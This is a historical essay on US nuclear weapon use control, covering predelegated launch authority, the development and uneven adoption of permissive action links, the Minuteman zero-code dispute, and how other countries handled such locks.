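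Eisenhower's instructions described several kinds of attack that could justify using nuclear weapons without a new order. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, lists a missile launched at the United States from a submarine, a major assault on large American forces abroad, and a nuclear attack on the United States. For attacks on forces overseas, the instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional weapons. If a conventional Soviet offensive had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany and the President was out of reach, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. This authority lasted only until he could reach the President or a successor.

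Eisenhower worried about how far down the chain of command this authority would go. At a meeting in June 1958 he said that giving it to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. According to the National Security Archive, a research centre that obtains the release of government records, that December he did not want those commanders to pass the authority to officers such as the Seventh Army commander in Europe without his specific approval. He also tightened the wording so that nobody would assume the authority through "accident or misinformation".

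Kennedy inherited these predelegation instructions. In January 1961 his aide McGeorge Bundy warned him that a subordinate commander who faced a large Russian military action and could not reach the President might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy, who ordered the locks, nevertheless let the instructions stand, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Feaver and Geers write that during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Norstad had prior authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe.

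After the crisis, in January 1963, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, told colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the President should decide how to respond. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that President Lyndon Johnson approve updated instructions. Johnson approved them, describing them as "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

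Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, found that until October 1968 U.S. instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the President died or disappeared during an attack. This applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever country was responsible. President Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow told him, "This was dangerous." Johnson changed the instructions to allow a limited response against the right country, and to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

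Feaver and Geers mention a reported 1976 plan to revoke some or all of the predelegation arrangements. The National Security Archive cites studies by Bruce Blair of the Brookings Institution indicating that predelegation continued at least through the late 1980s. The government has not said whether any of the arrangements remain in place.

### Locks and predelegation together

Feaver and Geers explain that predelegation, which gives a commander authority in advance, is useless if a coded lock physically prevents him from acting on it. He must therefore have everything he needs to issue a legitimate order, which also lets him make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below him. They consider this reliance on the commander's integrity predelegation's main weakness. In its favour, they note that it is cheap, keeps the commander's action legal, and lets a President take back control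 once communications return.

The contradiction disappears if the commanders with predelegated authority also hold the codes. The lock still restrains every unit below them. In the illustrative figures, suppose the message with an 80 per cent chance of arriving has to pass through two equally reliable links, from Washington to the European headquarters and from there to the unit. Each link then works about 89 per cent of the time. If the European commander survives and has both the authority and the codes, only the link to the unit matters when no message comes from Washington, and the chance of success rises from 0.719 to about 0.804.

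This arrangement would fit Eisenhower's wish to trust a handful of senior commanders but not the officers beneath them. It would not satisfy those in the military who expected local units to act for themselves. According to the State Department record, Stern told Acheson that the military were not worried about a missing "go" signal because they reasoned that aircraft commanders, as loyal Americans, would know a war was on and would attack.

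Stern saw two problems with relying on junior commanders to attack on their own. Their uncoordinated attacks would probably miss many targets, and an officer might mistake an accident for an attack. For example, Lincoln Air Force Base in Nebraska was only 40 miles from Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha. If a bomb went off by accident at the airfield beside the headquarters, a crew at Lincoln might see the mushroom cloud and conclude that the Soviet Union had attacked.

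A lock that only a headquarters could open would end this informal readiness. That was a real military loss and accounts for most of the gap in the table. But no President is known to have given local units in Europe a general right to fire on their own judgement, so the locks mostly took away an ability they had no authority to use.

### What won consent

The most persuasive argument for the locks was that they would let the military spread its weapons out. Weapons kept at a few storage sites are easy to guard but also easy to destroy. Moving them to many bases in a crisis makes them harder to wipe out but puts them within reach of more people, including foreign troops, and locks reduce that danger. Garwin remembered an Air Force commander who saw this advantage, and later histories of the locks give it as the reason the services came to accept them.

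A lock could therefore increase readiness by allowing a weapon to be kept at a dispersed site. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that a weapon has a 50 per cent chance of surviving a first strike in a central depot and a 60 per cent chance at a dispersed site. An unlocked weapon in the depot, with a unit that waits for orders, then succeeds 36 per cent of the time, and a locked weapon at the dispersed site succeeds 43.2 per cent of the time. The lock still makes the weapon very slightly less reliable, but the better chance of survival more than makes up for the loss. The chiefs' premise that no single device could improve both safety and readiness did not account for this effect.

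According to the National Security Archive, the halt in shipments to NATO allies lasted until plans to install the locks were under way, so anyone who wanted more warheads in Europe also had a political reason to accept the locks. At first, plans were enough, and the locks themselves could come later.

It is hard to tell how much either consideration influenced the Joint Chiefs. Lemnitzer did not mention dispersal when he discussed the locks with Holifield, although it was an obvious argument for them. The evidence that dispersal changed minds comes mostly from people looking back, and it probably describes how the services came to accept the locks over several years better than what the chiefs thought in 1962.

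The locks were also easier to accept because Kennedy's order committed the government to buying them without saying which level of command would control them. Officers who feared control from Washington could hope that their own headquarters would hold the codes, while officials who feared those officers could hope that the codes would be held elsewhere. But leaving this open also postponed the decision that would determine how much protection the locks gave.

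The locks also got a friendlier name, "permissive". Accounts differ on whether the original word was "preventive" (Garwin), "prescribed" (Holifield) or, in another version, "proscribed", which means forbidden. The new name cannot have done much to win over the chiefs in 1962, though Garwin thought it removed much of the opposition. The State Department record has Stern talking about a "permissive link" as early as February 1961, and Lemnitzer was still objecting to the device nineteen months later.

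### Answered or outvoted

The fear that the lock's own mechanism would fail was answered best. The scripts Lemnitzer sent to the White House in September 1962 describe rapid progress at Sandia on devices that met more of the military's requirements. Two Sandia technicians had joined a survey of NATO weapons, and the laboratory then developed a new device in six weeks and demonstrated it. This shows that the engineers were listening to the people who would use the locks, but not how the device would perform after years in the field.

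The communications problem was still unsolved by then, but the government had begun to measure it. McNamara ordered a study detailed enough to trace the network from each nuclear weapon site up to the American headquarters in Europe. The headquarters was also ordered to send simulated release messages to the sites through the normal chain of command, at random and without warning, and to report what needed fixing. The Joint Staff expected results by 1 October. These tests addressed the weakest figure in the calculation, and they would have been useful even without locks, because a unit waiting for a release order has to receive it whether or not its weapons are locked.

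Testing the communication lines could not address the fear that an attack would destroy the headquarters that held the codes. The government could give codes to several headquarters, or to the custodians, but each extra holder weakened the protection the locks gave. Wiesner had shown that a President could choose which of these two dangers to accept, and change his mind as a crisis developed, but not how to avoid both in a surprise attack.

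Kennedy's order overrode the doubts of the chiefs and the committee about locks on American-held weapons. Nobody had refuted the argument about delay, but Kennedy gave more weight to the danger of unauthorised use, or to treating allies alike, than the generals and the committee did. The opponents did not give up the argument. The Navy kept its weapons at sea free of such locks for decades, and by one disputed account Strategic Air Command set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to a row of zeros.

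## How does a nuclear weapon lock work, and how did its design improve?

Someone who wants to get past a lock can pick it or bypass it. Picking a coded lock means finding out the code, by guessing or by studying the device for clues. Bypassing it means making the weapon work without the code, as a car thief does by hot-wiring an engine. The designers of nuclear locks thought bypass was harder to prevent. They could make guessing hopeless by adding digits and limiting the number of tries, but a thief who has the whole bomb, some tools and enough time can work on parts other than the lock.

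Public sources cover the principles of these locks, called permissive action links (PALs), much better than their mechanisms. Bellovin (2004), a computer security researcher without a clearance, studied PALs using libraries and government documents. He concluded in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* that he still knew nothing definite about how they work.

### A switch that waits for a code

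The coded switch began as a safety device, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history by a longtime Sandia engineer. Sandia already built flight sensors into warheads, but these were no use in a demolition charge, which soldiers put in place by hand. Donald Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, invented a switch that sat inside the weapon and closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside. The pulses could replace flight as the signal because an accident was very unlikely to produce them.

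Sandia described this work to Harold Agnew at a routine briefing in 1960. When he came back from the NATO bases that December, he realised that the same switch could keep a weapon locked until Americans supplied the pulses. The switch therefore existed before anyone thought of it as a lock, which would explain why Sandia's chronology dates the first lock to 1960.

Stevens describes the finished lock as a switch in the warhead's arming circuits that stays open until the right code closes it. The rest of how the lock works is mostly inferred. Bellovin guessed that PALs keep electrical energy from the detonators, perhaps by controlling one of the weapon's safety switches. But Stevens writes that Sandia always kept the hardware for safety and for use control separate, which counts against the idea that PALs control a safety switch.

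Another theory is that the code decrypts the timing of the explosive charges, which would go off out of step without it. Bellovin found no published evidence for this and thought it would be very difficult to do in a bomb with a spherical core. He was more confident about the general principle of finding and blocking the one path that every user has to take, and he recommended it to designers of computer security.

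### From combination locks to category F

A declassified government list describes several of the early locks. The online *Document Library* of The President and the Bomb dates the list to 1975, but that is probably a few years too early, because the list mentions the Department of Energy, which was founded in 1977. Later accounts add categories C and F but disagree about some details, and category C may just be a late version of B.

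| Lock | Code length | What it did or added |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Three digits at first, later four or five | Blocked a circuit, a necessary part or access to the controls; with a longer code, two people could each hold half |
| Category A | Four digits (five in some accounts) | An electromechanical switch for missiles, which the crew unlocked on the ground with a portable controller |
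| Category B | Four digits | Let an aircrew unlock a bomb from the cockpit; also let crews check a code, change it or relock the weapon; later models limited the number of tries |
| Category C | Six digits | Limited the number of tries |
| Category D | Six digits | Accepted several codes, including codes for training and for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | Twelve digits | Kept most of category D's features and lengthened the code |

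The newer types of lock replaced the older ones slowly, but each dealt with a practical problem. With a category B lock, for example, an aircraft on alert no longer had to wait on the ground for its code. It could take off with its bomb locked and receive the code in the air if its radio worked.

Category D locks eased the trade-off Wiesner had described in 1962 between one shared code and a separate code for each weapon. According to the declassified list, they had six unlocking codes, any of which would let the weapon arm, so a weapon could belong to several groups at once. For example, a headquarters might use one code to release the artillery shells in a single sector and another to release every weapon in the theatre.

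A training code produces a realistic response without unlocking anything. Crews can use it to rehearse the whole procedure without taking a real code out of its safe, and the practice makes them less likely to make mistakes in war.

### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose a thief can try one code every ten seconds. A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible codes, and on average he will have to try about half of them, which takes about 14 hours. He is unlikely to get that long alone with a bomb on a guarded base, but he may well if he has taken it somewhere else.

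Now suppose the lock allows only ten tries. (The real limits are secret.) His chance of success is then ten divided by the number of possible codes, however patient he is.

| Code length | Average time to guess, with no limit | Chance of success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 14 hours | 1 in 1,000 |
| Six digits | 58 days | 1 in 100,000 |
| Twelve digits | About 160,000 years | 1 in 100 billion |

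A lock that accepts several codes is a little easier to open by guessing. If any of six codes will open a six-digit lock, the chance of success in ten tries rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 17,000. This small added risk is worth accepting because having several codes makes it possible to unlock weapons in groups.

A limit on tries can also hurt the "always" side. A crew that has received a garbled code will fail every time, however carefully it types. If the lock disables the weapon after too many failures, a saboteur who cannot set off the bomb can still ruin it by entering nonsense. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), the current order on the subject, calls this kind of harm "denial of authorized use". Ordinary typing mistakes pose little danger. A crew that mistypes a code one time in twenty would get it wrong ten times in a row about once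 in ten trillion attempts, if the mistakes are independent.

### Burying the lock, then ruining the weapon

Engineers attached the first locks to the weapons' existing circuitry, and they soon saw that a skilled person could bypass them within hours. Designers then put the locks deep inside the weapon, so that an intruder would have to take it apart to reach them. Bellovin found that some early locks also carried false markings to mislead anyone without the manual.

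These tricks worked only if the intruder had not seen the manual. In 1961 Stevens noticed that the manuals and training courses Sandia prepared for the armed services described the weapons' electrical systems in extreme detail, which he called an Achilles heel. In an appendix to a report by the weapons laboratories, he reviewed how much the manuals for two thermonuclear weapons revealed and how many copies would be distributed.

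A buried lock still only delays an intruder, so Kennedy's order of June 1962 had also called for the self-destruction mechanism that Wiesner wanted. If someone tried to bypass the lock, the mechanism would wreck parts the weapon needed, without causing a nuclear explosion. After his first mistake, the intruder would still have the nuclear material, but he would need something like a weapons plant to turn it back into a bomb.

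The Livermore laboratory started this work, and the Atomic Energy Commission had moved it to Sandia by mid-1963. Sandia finished the development projects by the end of 1965 and, Stevens writes, set the technology aside for a future customer.

In the meantime, if an enemy was about to overrun a storage site, army soldiers were to fasten explosive charges to the weapons and blow them up. Stevens later watched troops practise this at sites all over Europe. Their efficiency impressed him, but on reflection he was astonished at how much damage destroying a whole site would do to its surroundings. Pentagon officials asked the laboratories for less conspicuous methods, and later for one that would destroy critical parts of a weapon without detonating its high explosive.

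The Department of Defense now describes two such systems, neither of which is on every weapon. With command disablement, a person deliberately breaks essential components without violence. An active protection system detects when someone tries to reach critical components and automatically damages those components. Command disablement fails if the guards die or run away before they can use it. An automatic system doesn't need guards to trigger it, but a false alarm could disable a loyal crew's weapon.

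It is unclear how well the newest locks resist bypass. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who said that bypassing a PAL should be about as complex as removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. Bypassing a category F PAL appeared impossible to Bellovin, but he had no access to secret tests, and nobody would publish a successful method. The Department of Energy is more cautious, stating in its order that "prevent" implies an absolute assurance that nobody can guarantee. A classified attachment specifies how long use-control equipment must delay an intruder. The department also directs researchers to pursue technologies that would make unauthorised use impossible without remanufacturing the weapon, which suggests that at least some current weapons fall short of that standard.

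### Engineers against their own locks

Sandia tested its locks by having engineers attack them, a practice it called "blackhatting". It first gave a prototype to the National Security Agency, the government's code-breaking organisation, which tried for about two weeks to pick the code and failed. John Kane, who worked in the same division as Wilkes, was not satisfied, so he ran his own experiments and found a way to pick it.

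Stevens concluded that a tester's deep knowledge of the technology might matter more than independence from the designer. One episode is little evidence for a general rule, but it shows that expert outsiders' failure to defeat a lock is weak evidence that the lock is strong.

Sandia then made these attacks routine. While choosing between electromechanical and electronic switches for the next lock, it appointed an engineer to attack each kind. From 1963 to 1965 it also paid two outside organisations to attack designs for the more advanced system. Unlike ordinary weapons engineering, this work had no performance specification to test against. Nobody had defined the threats or decided how a weapon should respond to them, much the same gap that Taylor had found in 1962.

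The attackers tested only the hardware and ignored the handling of codes and other procedures. That was a serious omission if Feaver was right that later reviews found more faults in the rules and the people than in the equipment.

Locks could also fail without any attacker. Sandia rushed out kits for the first missiles about seven months after the money became available, and in Europe the PALs' batteries and battery chargers began to develop faults. These faults partly bear out Lemnitzer's warning about hurried devices, though engineers could repair or replace the power supply. Sandia sent two engineers to work with the troops and report back so it could change the designs. Stevens credits the two engineers with easing some of the military's extreme resentment of equipment that many officers thought civilians had forced on them.

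### Managing the codes

A nuclear weapon's lock works only if its code stays secret, and people have to choose the code, enter it into the weapon, change it from time to time and deliver it when the weapon's use is ordered. Sandia's engineers helped American officers in Europe set up the first system for managing these codes. Over the next 30 to 40 years, the system accumulated equipment of different ages for different weapons, which made it hard to maintain.

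Sandia began work on a replacement in 1995. Sandia Lab News' *Modernized system to manage codes for nation's nuclear weapons complete* reports that the new Code Management System first went into operation for the weapons in Europe on 30 November 2001. It consisted of nine software and five hardware products, with about 160,000 lines of code. The field equipment fitted into a kit the size of a small suitcase. Troops used it to lock and unlock weapons, change their codes and keep track of them. Sandia planned to replace the remaining old equipment by early 2004.

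The main security improvement was in how codes are changed. A technician who carries a readable code to a weapon can copy or lose it. With the new system and a modification to the B61 bomb, the code stays encrypted until it is inside the weapon, so the people who install it never need to see it.

Encryption also makes it less dangerous to store codes near the weapons. According to Bellovin, air bases hold encrypted PAL codes, while the card the President carries contains only the codes that prove his identity. Bellovin suggested that the President's order could include the key to decrypt the base's codes. If so, one message would carry both the order and the means to unlock the weapons, the simple arrangement Wiesner preferred.

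### Strong links and weak links

Modern weapons also contain devices that look like locks but exist to prevent accidents. According to the Department of Defense, a barrier around the parts essential for a detonation keeps out stray electrical energy, such as lightning. Energy can enter only through switches called strong links, which are built to survive a severe accident. Each link lets energy through only when it receives its own complicated pattern of pulses. A person must supply the pattern for one link, and the weapon usually generates the pattern for another when it senses that it is on the right flight path.

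A weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails early in a fire or crash. Designers try to put it next to a strong link so that both are exposed to the same heat or shock. The weak link breaks first, which disables the weapon before the barrier fails.

These devices help a weapon meet the one-in-a-million limit for accidents. If two strong links each failed independently in one accident in a thousand, both would fail in one accident in a million. Engineers had used this kind of multiplication in the 1960s for a different safety problem, but Stevens distrusted it because it tends to hide how errors in the separate estimates add up. The failures may also be connected, since a fire hot enough to destroy one link may destroy the other.

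A strong link's pattern only has to be one that no accident is likely to produce. It does not have to be secret, and Bellovin found that the government does not classify it. A PAL code has to stop people, so it would be worthless if the government published it. This difference also explains why the government can set a numerical target for accidents but has published no comparable figure for theft. Engineers can estimate how often lightning or fire would produce the wrong signal, but a thief can learn from his failures and change his method.

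Sandia kept safety switches separate from PALs partly because the two should operate at different times. A safety switch should close as late as possible, ideally after the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target. A PAL should unlock soon after the order arrives so that the weapon is ready. A single switch could not do both jobs well. When Livermore proposed a mechanical device in 1966 that would have combined safety with use control, Jack Howard of Sandia urged the Air Force's advisers to think carefully before combining them.

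The timing caused trouble with B61 bombs on F-4 fighters that stood on alert for NATO. The ageing aircraft could not send the strong link's signal in flight, so Stevens wanted the loading crew to send it on the ground when they entered the PAL code, which he understood to be as late as practicable. The Air Force instead chose to disable the link when it loaded the bomb. The fighters then stood on alert in peacetime with bombs that were still locked against their crews but had lost one of their two main protections against an accidental nuclear explosion.

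## Where were the locks delayed, emptied of effect or refused, and why?

Kennedy's June 1962 order covered only the weapons for NATO commands, and locking even those took more than a decade. The Air Force fitted its long-range missiles with a lock that probably restrained nobody until 1977, and the Navy kept coded locks off its missile submarines until the 1990s. Britain relied on its officers instead of locks. A few other states wanted American help with locks, or might have had it, and had to consider who designed a lock as well as how strong it was.

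### Short-range weapons in Europe

The Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey were supposed to get locks first. When the Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962, some locks were in service, but none had reached the Jupiters in Turkey. According to a history of PALs on Columbia University's website, the Joint Chiefs, on Kennedy's instructions, ordered the American commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the President's explicit permission. Turkish troops controlled the missiles, and Americans controlled only the warheads. So the safeguard, much like the sentry Agnew had seen on the runway, depended on American soldiers wrecking an ally's equipment in time.

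Eric Schlosser, a journalist who wrote a history of American nuclear accidents, writes in *Almost Everything in Dr. Strangelove Was True* (Common Dreams, 2014) that most NATO weapons were fitted with locks in the mid-1960s. That could still have left many without them. According to the National Security Archive, McNamara put the number of weapons in NATO Europe at 7,000 in the late 1960s, so if nine in ten had locks, 700 would not have.

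In July 1974 two NATO members came close to war. The military government of Greece organised a coup in Cyprus on 15 July, and Turkey invaded the island five days later. Both countries hosted American nuclear weapons. The US Department of Defense's *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*, an official history, recounts how Greece withdrew its military from NATO in anger at American policy. Congress then suspended military aid to Turkey, which responded by closing American intelligence posts.

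During the quarrel, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger learned that many tactical weapons, meant for short-range battlefield use, had no PAL, and that some commanders in the quarrelling countries wanted those weapons. Columbia University's history cites a memoir by Thomas Reed, a former Secretary of the Air Force, for this story. Reed did not name the two countries, but the date points to Greece and Turkey.

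Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, assured his British counterpart that the weapons in both countries "had been secured". The National Security Archive's documents show that officials were still worried after the fighting ended. In August 1975 General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told President Gerald Ford that "a couple of Turks" had wandered into certain areas, presumably the storage sites. Schlesinger's plan for avoiding a "nasty incident" was to tell the Turkish government that there had been some mistake and get the weapons out.

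Moving nuclear weapons out of a country takes aircraft, time and a host government that does not object. A lock gives some protection in the meantime, so its absence matters most in a crisis like this one. The Pentagon needed about two more years to finish fitting PALs to the tactical weapons.

No commander in Europe is known to have refused the locks outright. The delay probably had more ordinary causes. In 1962 Wiesner had no lock to offer for the smallest weapons. Services that resented the equipment had little reason to hurry, and their civilian superiors did not press them because these officials did not know how many locks were missing. Schlesinger found out only after about a year as Secretary of Defense.

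Many of the locks that were installed were crude. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks, according to a 1987 book by Peter Stein and Feaver that Columbia University's history cites. Another version of this finding applies the fraction to all American nuclear weapons, which can't be right. The United States had more than 20,000 nuclear weapons, and half of that is more than it had in all of Europe. Thousands of the weapons outside Europe were at sea and had no such locks.

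The mechanical locks were mostly on artillery shells, demolition charges and the older Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles. Some of the weapons that troops would have taken closest to the enemy therefore had the weakest protection. Given the 1981 figure, whoever declared the job complete in 1976 must have counted a mechanical lock as a PAL.

### Minuteman and the eight zeros

Pairs of officers in buried launch centres could fire the Minuteman missiles, which stood in silos in the rural United States. The Pentagon considered locking the missiles even though foreign soldiers did not come near them. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), a memorandum of 10 August, postponed the decision until officials had received and considered a feasibility report.

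The Air Force and the Navy opposed locks on weapons that only they handled. Schlosser's article in Common Dreams gives several of their reasons. Like Lemnitzer, they feared that the code might never arrive. An Air Force general also warned that a lock would let enemy agents "dud" the whole Minuteman force. This worry was reasonable, because a saboteur who found a way to jam the locks might disable hundreds of missiles at once instead of having to visit each silo. The Air Force also saw the locks as an insult to its people.

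The Joint Chiefs preferred to rely on discipline, through the two-person rule and a new screening programme that kept people with psychological or drug problems away from the weapons. Schlosser writes that in early 1964 only such measures could have stopped an American bomber or missile crew from attacking the Soviet Union.

Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, before he became a scholar of nuclear command. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), he wrote that the Air Force installed locks on the missiles, but that Strategic Air Command "quietly decided" to set them all to zeros. His crew's checklist included making sure that nobody had accidentally dialled any other digit into the panel. Blair thought the command worried less about an unauthorised launch than about the locks interfering with a real order. When he told McNamara this in January 2004, McNamara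 was "absolutely shocked and outraged". McNamara considered the locks essential to central control and had believed for forty years that he had personally seen to them.

The House Armed Services Committee later asked the Air Force whether the story was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the reply that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM", meaning a Minuteman missile. Blair (2015), in a rebuttal, quotes a longer version, "to enable or launch". Enabling a missile makes it ready to accept a launch command, and the crew then launches it in a separate step by turning keys.

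Blair claimed that before 1977 the panel "had to be set to eight zeroes" before the crew turned their keys, and that the crews knew this. The Air Force denied that anyone had *used* such a code. Since nobody has ever fired a Minuteman in war, the denial could be literally true even if every panel in the force was set to zeros and would have worked. But the Air Force also named Blair as the source of the claim, so it evidently meant to contradict him.

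Blair supported his account with two technical manuals and Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977:

| | Before the change (1973 manual) | After the change (1978 manual) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal setting of the code wheels | 00000000 | "P7" repeated six times |
| Does the launch checklist tell the crew to enter an unlock code? | No; a crew member just turns a switch to "enable" | Yes, before turning the switch |
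| Where the code is in peacetime | In the launch centre | Outside it; the code arrives with the launch order |

The zeros in the 1973 manual don't by themselves show that the wartime code was all zeros. The manual gives them as the setting "under normal conditions", and the normal setting in the 1978 manual was certainly not the wartime code. The checklist is much better evidence because it has no step for entering a code. If the crew entered nothing before turning the switch, the wheels were still at zero when the missiles became ready to fire.

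The dispute may come down to what counts as a code. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the panel that sent the enabling command. Perhaps the equipment stored the real code and the crew's wheels did nothing. That would make the Air Force right that eight zeros never enabled a missile, and Blair right that a crew needed nothing from outside. In *Mad Fiction*, a review of Schlosser's book, Blair (2014) wrote that launch crews needed no unlock codes before 1977. Against this reading, Schlosser writes that more than one of his own sources told him the code was eight zeros at every Minuteman site.

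Strategic Air Command's history agrees with Blair on the question of control. It describes a plan to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by "removing the launch enable code", so the centres must have had both until then. Blair explains in his review that a single crew of two could "vote" to launch. Unless another crew vetoed the vote, the squadron's fifty missiles would fire when a timer ran out, at least half an hour later.

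The zeros did not violate the terms of Kennedy's order, because the order was about NATO weapons. People still often describe them as defiance of it, and Nextgov reports that Blair thought they violated its spirit. The policy the command frustrated was McNamara's, and it did not tell him.

In 2004 Blair linked the change of 1977 to the warnings about terrorists that he had been sending to the Air Force and Congress. The command's history gives another reason. It wanted to save money by employing fewer launch officers. According to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting*, the programme cut Minuteman crew numbers by a third and let one of the two officers sleep during a shift. That undermined the two-person rule, so the command needed a lock that would stop the other officer from launching alone. (Blair says crews had been sleeping on duty for years, and that the Air Force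 ignored it.)

The new lock therefore replaced a human safeguard that the command no longer wanted to pay for. The Los Angeles Times' *'Peace Through Deterrence' in Underground Bunkers* describes crews of the late 1980s who had to dial in a code they did not hold. Today the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes, according to Air Force Global Strike Command, so the units that would fire the missiles no longer choose them.

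The Air Force handled bombers differently. Bombs in storage had working PALs, but Blair writes that when crews loaded them onto alert aircraft, the crews set the PALs to zero and relied on a coded cockpit switch that controlled the bomb bay. This protected against theft from storage and against a disloyal aircrew, but a bomb removed from an alert aircraft had no working lock of its own. Unlocking the PALs from the cockpit would have avoided this gap, but the B-1 bomber lacked the equipment, apparently to save money.

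### The Navy's exemption

Nuclear weapons are hard to steal from a missile submarine because it has no foreign troops aboard and a thief would have to capture the ship. The Navy did accept PALs for weapons such as nuclear depth charges but, according to Columbia University's history, activated them only when it brought the weapons ashore, where theft was more plausible.

The Navy also had particularly good reason to worry about communications, because seawater blocks most radio signals. Extremely low frequency radio can reach a submerged submarine but carries only about one bit a minute after error correction. An eight-digit code takes about 27 bits to encode, so it would take nearly half an hour to arrive, and a twelve-digit code would take about 40 minutes. Very low frequency radio is much faster, roughly as fast as a slow teleprinter, but the submarine has to keep an antenna near the surface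 to receive it.

Wiesner's answer to Lemnitzer, that the code can travel with the order, applies to submarines too. Blair notes that a modern launch order, including the code, is about as long as a tweet. Locks would, however, have taken away the Navy's ability to fire after an attack that killed everyone who could send a message. A force whose main purpose is to retaliate after such an attack has more reason than most to value that ability.

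The Navy relied on its crews instead of codes to prevent unauthorized launches. Launching a missile required several keys, announcements over the ship's loudspeakers and the participation of most of the crew, so a captain who wanted to start a war would have had to persuade or deceive many people. This protected well against one madman or a small conspiracy, but less well against an honest mistake, because a whole crew could share a false belief that war had begun.

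The submarines did not receive a use-control system until around 1997. It seems to control access to the launch equipment rather than the warhead, though some accounts call it a PAL. Schlosser describes two safes aboard each Trident submarine. One holds the launch keys, and the other holds the combination to the first. The combination to the second safe has to come by radio. If an attack has destroyed Washington and the combination never comes, the crew can open the safes with a blowtorch.

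This lock is weak by the standards of the Sandia engineers, who worried about intruders with tools and a few hours. But it suits a submarine well. Cutting open two safes is slow and conspicuous, so a few people could hardly do it in secret, while a crew that had really lost its government could still retaliate. The Navy gave up very little of the "always" it had defended for thirty years.

The end of the Cold War had probably also made a sudden attack on communications seem less likely. And the Navy had learned that its radio links could increase the risk of an unauthorized launch. In the 1990s, Blair writes, a secret Pentagon investigation found that hackers could take over the main radio site that sent launch orders to Trident submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected order. The Air Force did not adopt the same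 rule for Minuteman crews, because in a surprise attack its missiles might be destroyed during the delay.

### Britain's trusted officers

In 2007 the BBC reported that the Royal Air Force's nuclear bombs, in service until 1998, had never had coded locks. To arm one, somebody opened a small panel and turned a bicycle-lock type of key. Government papers showed that Solly Zuckerman, the chief scientific adviser, had recommended PALs in 1966. The Royal Navy replied that it would be invidious to suggest that senior officers might disobey clear orders in difficult circumstances, and neither service installed the locks.

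The reply did not really answer Zuckerman, because an organisation can trust its officers and still want protection against the rare exception, or against a thief who is not an officer. The American Air Force had been just as offended by the suggestion that its people needed locks, but in Britain the objection prevailed.

Britain also had a practical reason not to require launch codes on its submarines, which now carry all its nuclear weapons. A few Soviet missiles could have destroyed the government in London within minutes, along with any codes held there. Because Britain normally has only one submarine on patrol, losing the codes might have disabled its entire deterrent. Each prime minister leaves sealed instructions aboard for the commander to open if the government no longer exists, but a commander who needed a code from London might not be able to carry them out.

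This explains the decisions about submarines better than those about bombs. The Air Force kept its bombs at airfields, within easy reach of a telephone, so locks would have reduced readiness only slightly. Bombs there were also easier to steal than weapons on a submarine.

### Locks from another country

The United States also had reason to want good locks on foreign weapons, because an unauthorised launch by anyone might kill Americans. According to Columbia University's history, the United States approached the Soviet Union about PALs as early as 1971, but Soviet officials were not interested. Reed's memoir describes the Soviet system as "people watching people who watched still other people", although a former Soviet general has implied that it also had some technical controls.

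France wanted American help and had reason to. During a generals' revolt in Algeria in the early 1960s, by one account, the French government set off a nuclear test device to keep it out of the rebels' hands. Legal limits prevented American scientists from handing over designs, so in the early 1970s the two sides adopted a method called negative guidance, in which French scientists described their work and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track.

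This was a slow way to transfer technology, but it let the French design and build their own locks, so they knew what was inside them and held all the codes. The Americans could mislead the French about which ideas would work, but could not easily hide anything in the finished locks.

China asked for American help with PALs in the early 1990s, and the Clinton administration refused because it thought that explaining them would reveal too much about the design of American weapons. Engineers had made PALs harder to bypass by building them deeper into the weapon, which probably also made them harder to share, since explaining the lock meant describing more of the weapon.

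After the attacks of September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists might steal a Pakistani weapon, and they considered sharing PAL technology with Pakistan. They decided that the law did not allow it. Some American experts favoured sharing anyway, and Agnew said that the most important thing was to prevent unauthorised use, whichever country owned the weapon. The Pakistanis had their own objection. They feared that an American lock would contain a hidden "kill switch" that the United States could use to disable their arsenal. (The Pentagon has a similar worry about AI vendors and their models.)

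The fear was technically reasonable, because a supplier could secretly add a disabling code. Some American PALs accept a code that disables the weapon, and Columbia University's history mentions a report that some can receive such a command remotely. The buyer would want to take the lock apart to check, but a good PAL resists that kind of examination and may ruin the weapon if someone attempts it. Even if the buyer opened one lock and found nothing, another might still contain the code.

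Pakistan most feared a war with India in which Washington wanted to keep it from using its weapons. A kill switch would also be most useful to the United States in that war, and American promises could not remove this conflict of interest.

The United States and Pakistan settled for help that did not involve the weapons themselves. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent about $100 million since 2001 on helicopters, night-vision equipment, nuclear detectors and training for the Pakistani forces that guarded the arsenal. Pakistan is believed to have built its own version of the PAL, which would mean that it wanted a lock that no foreign government had supplied.

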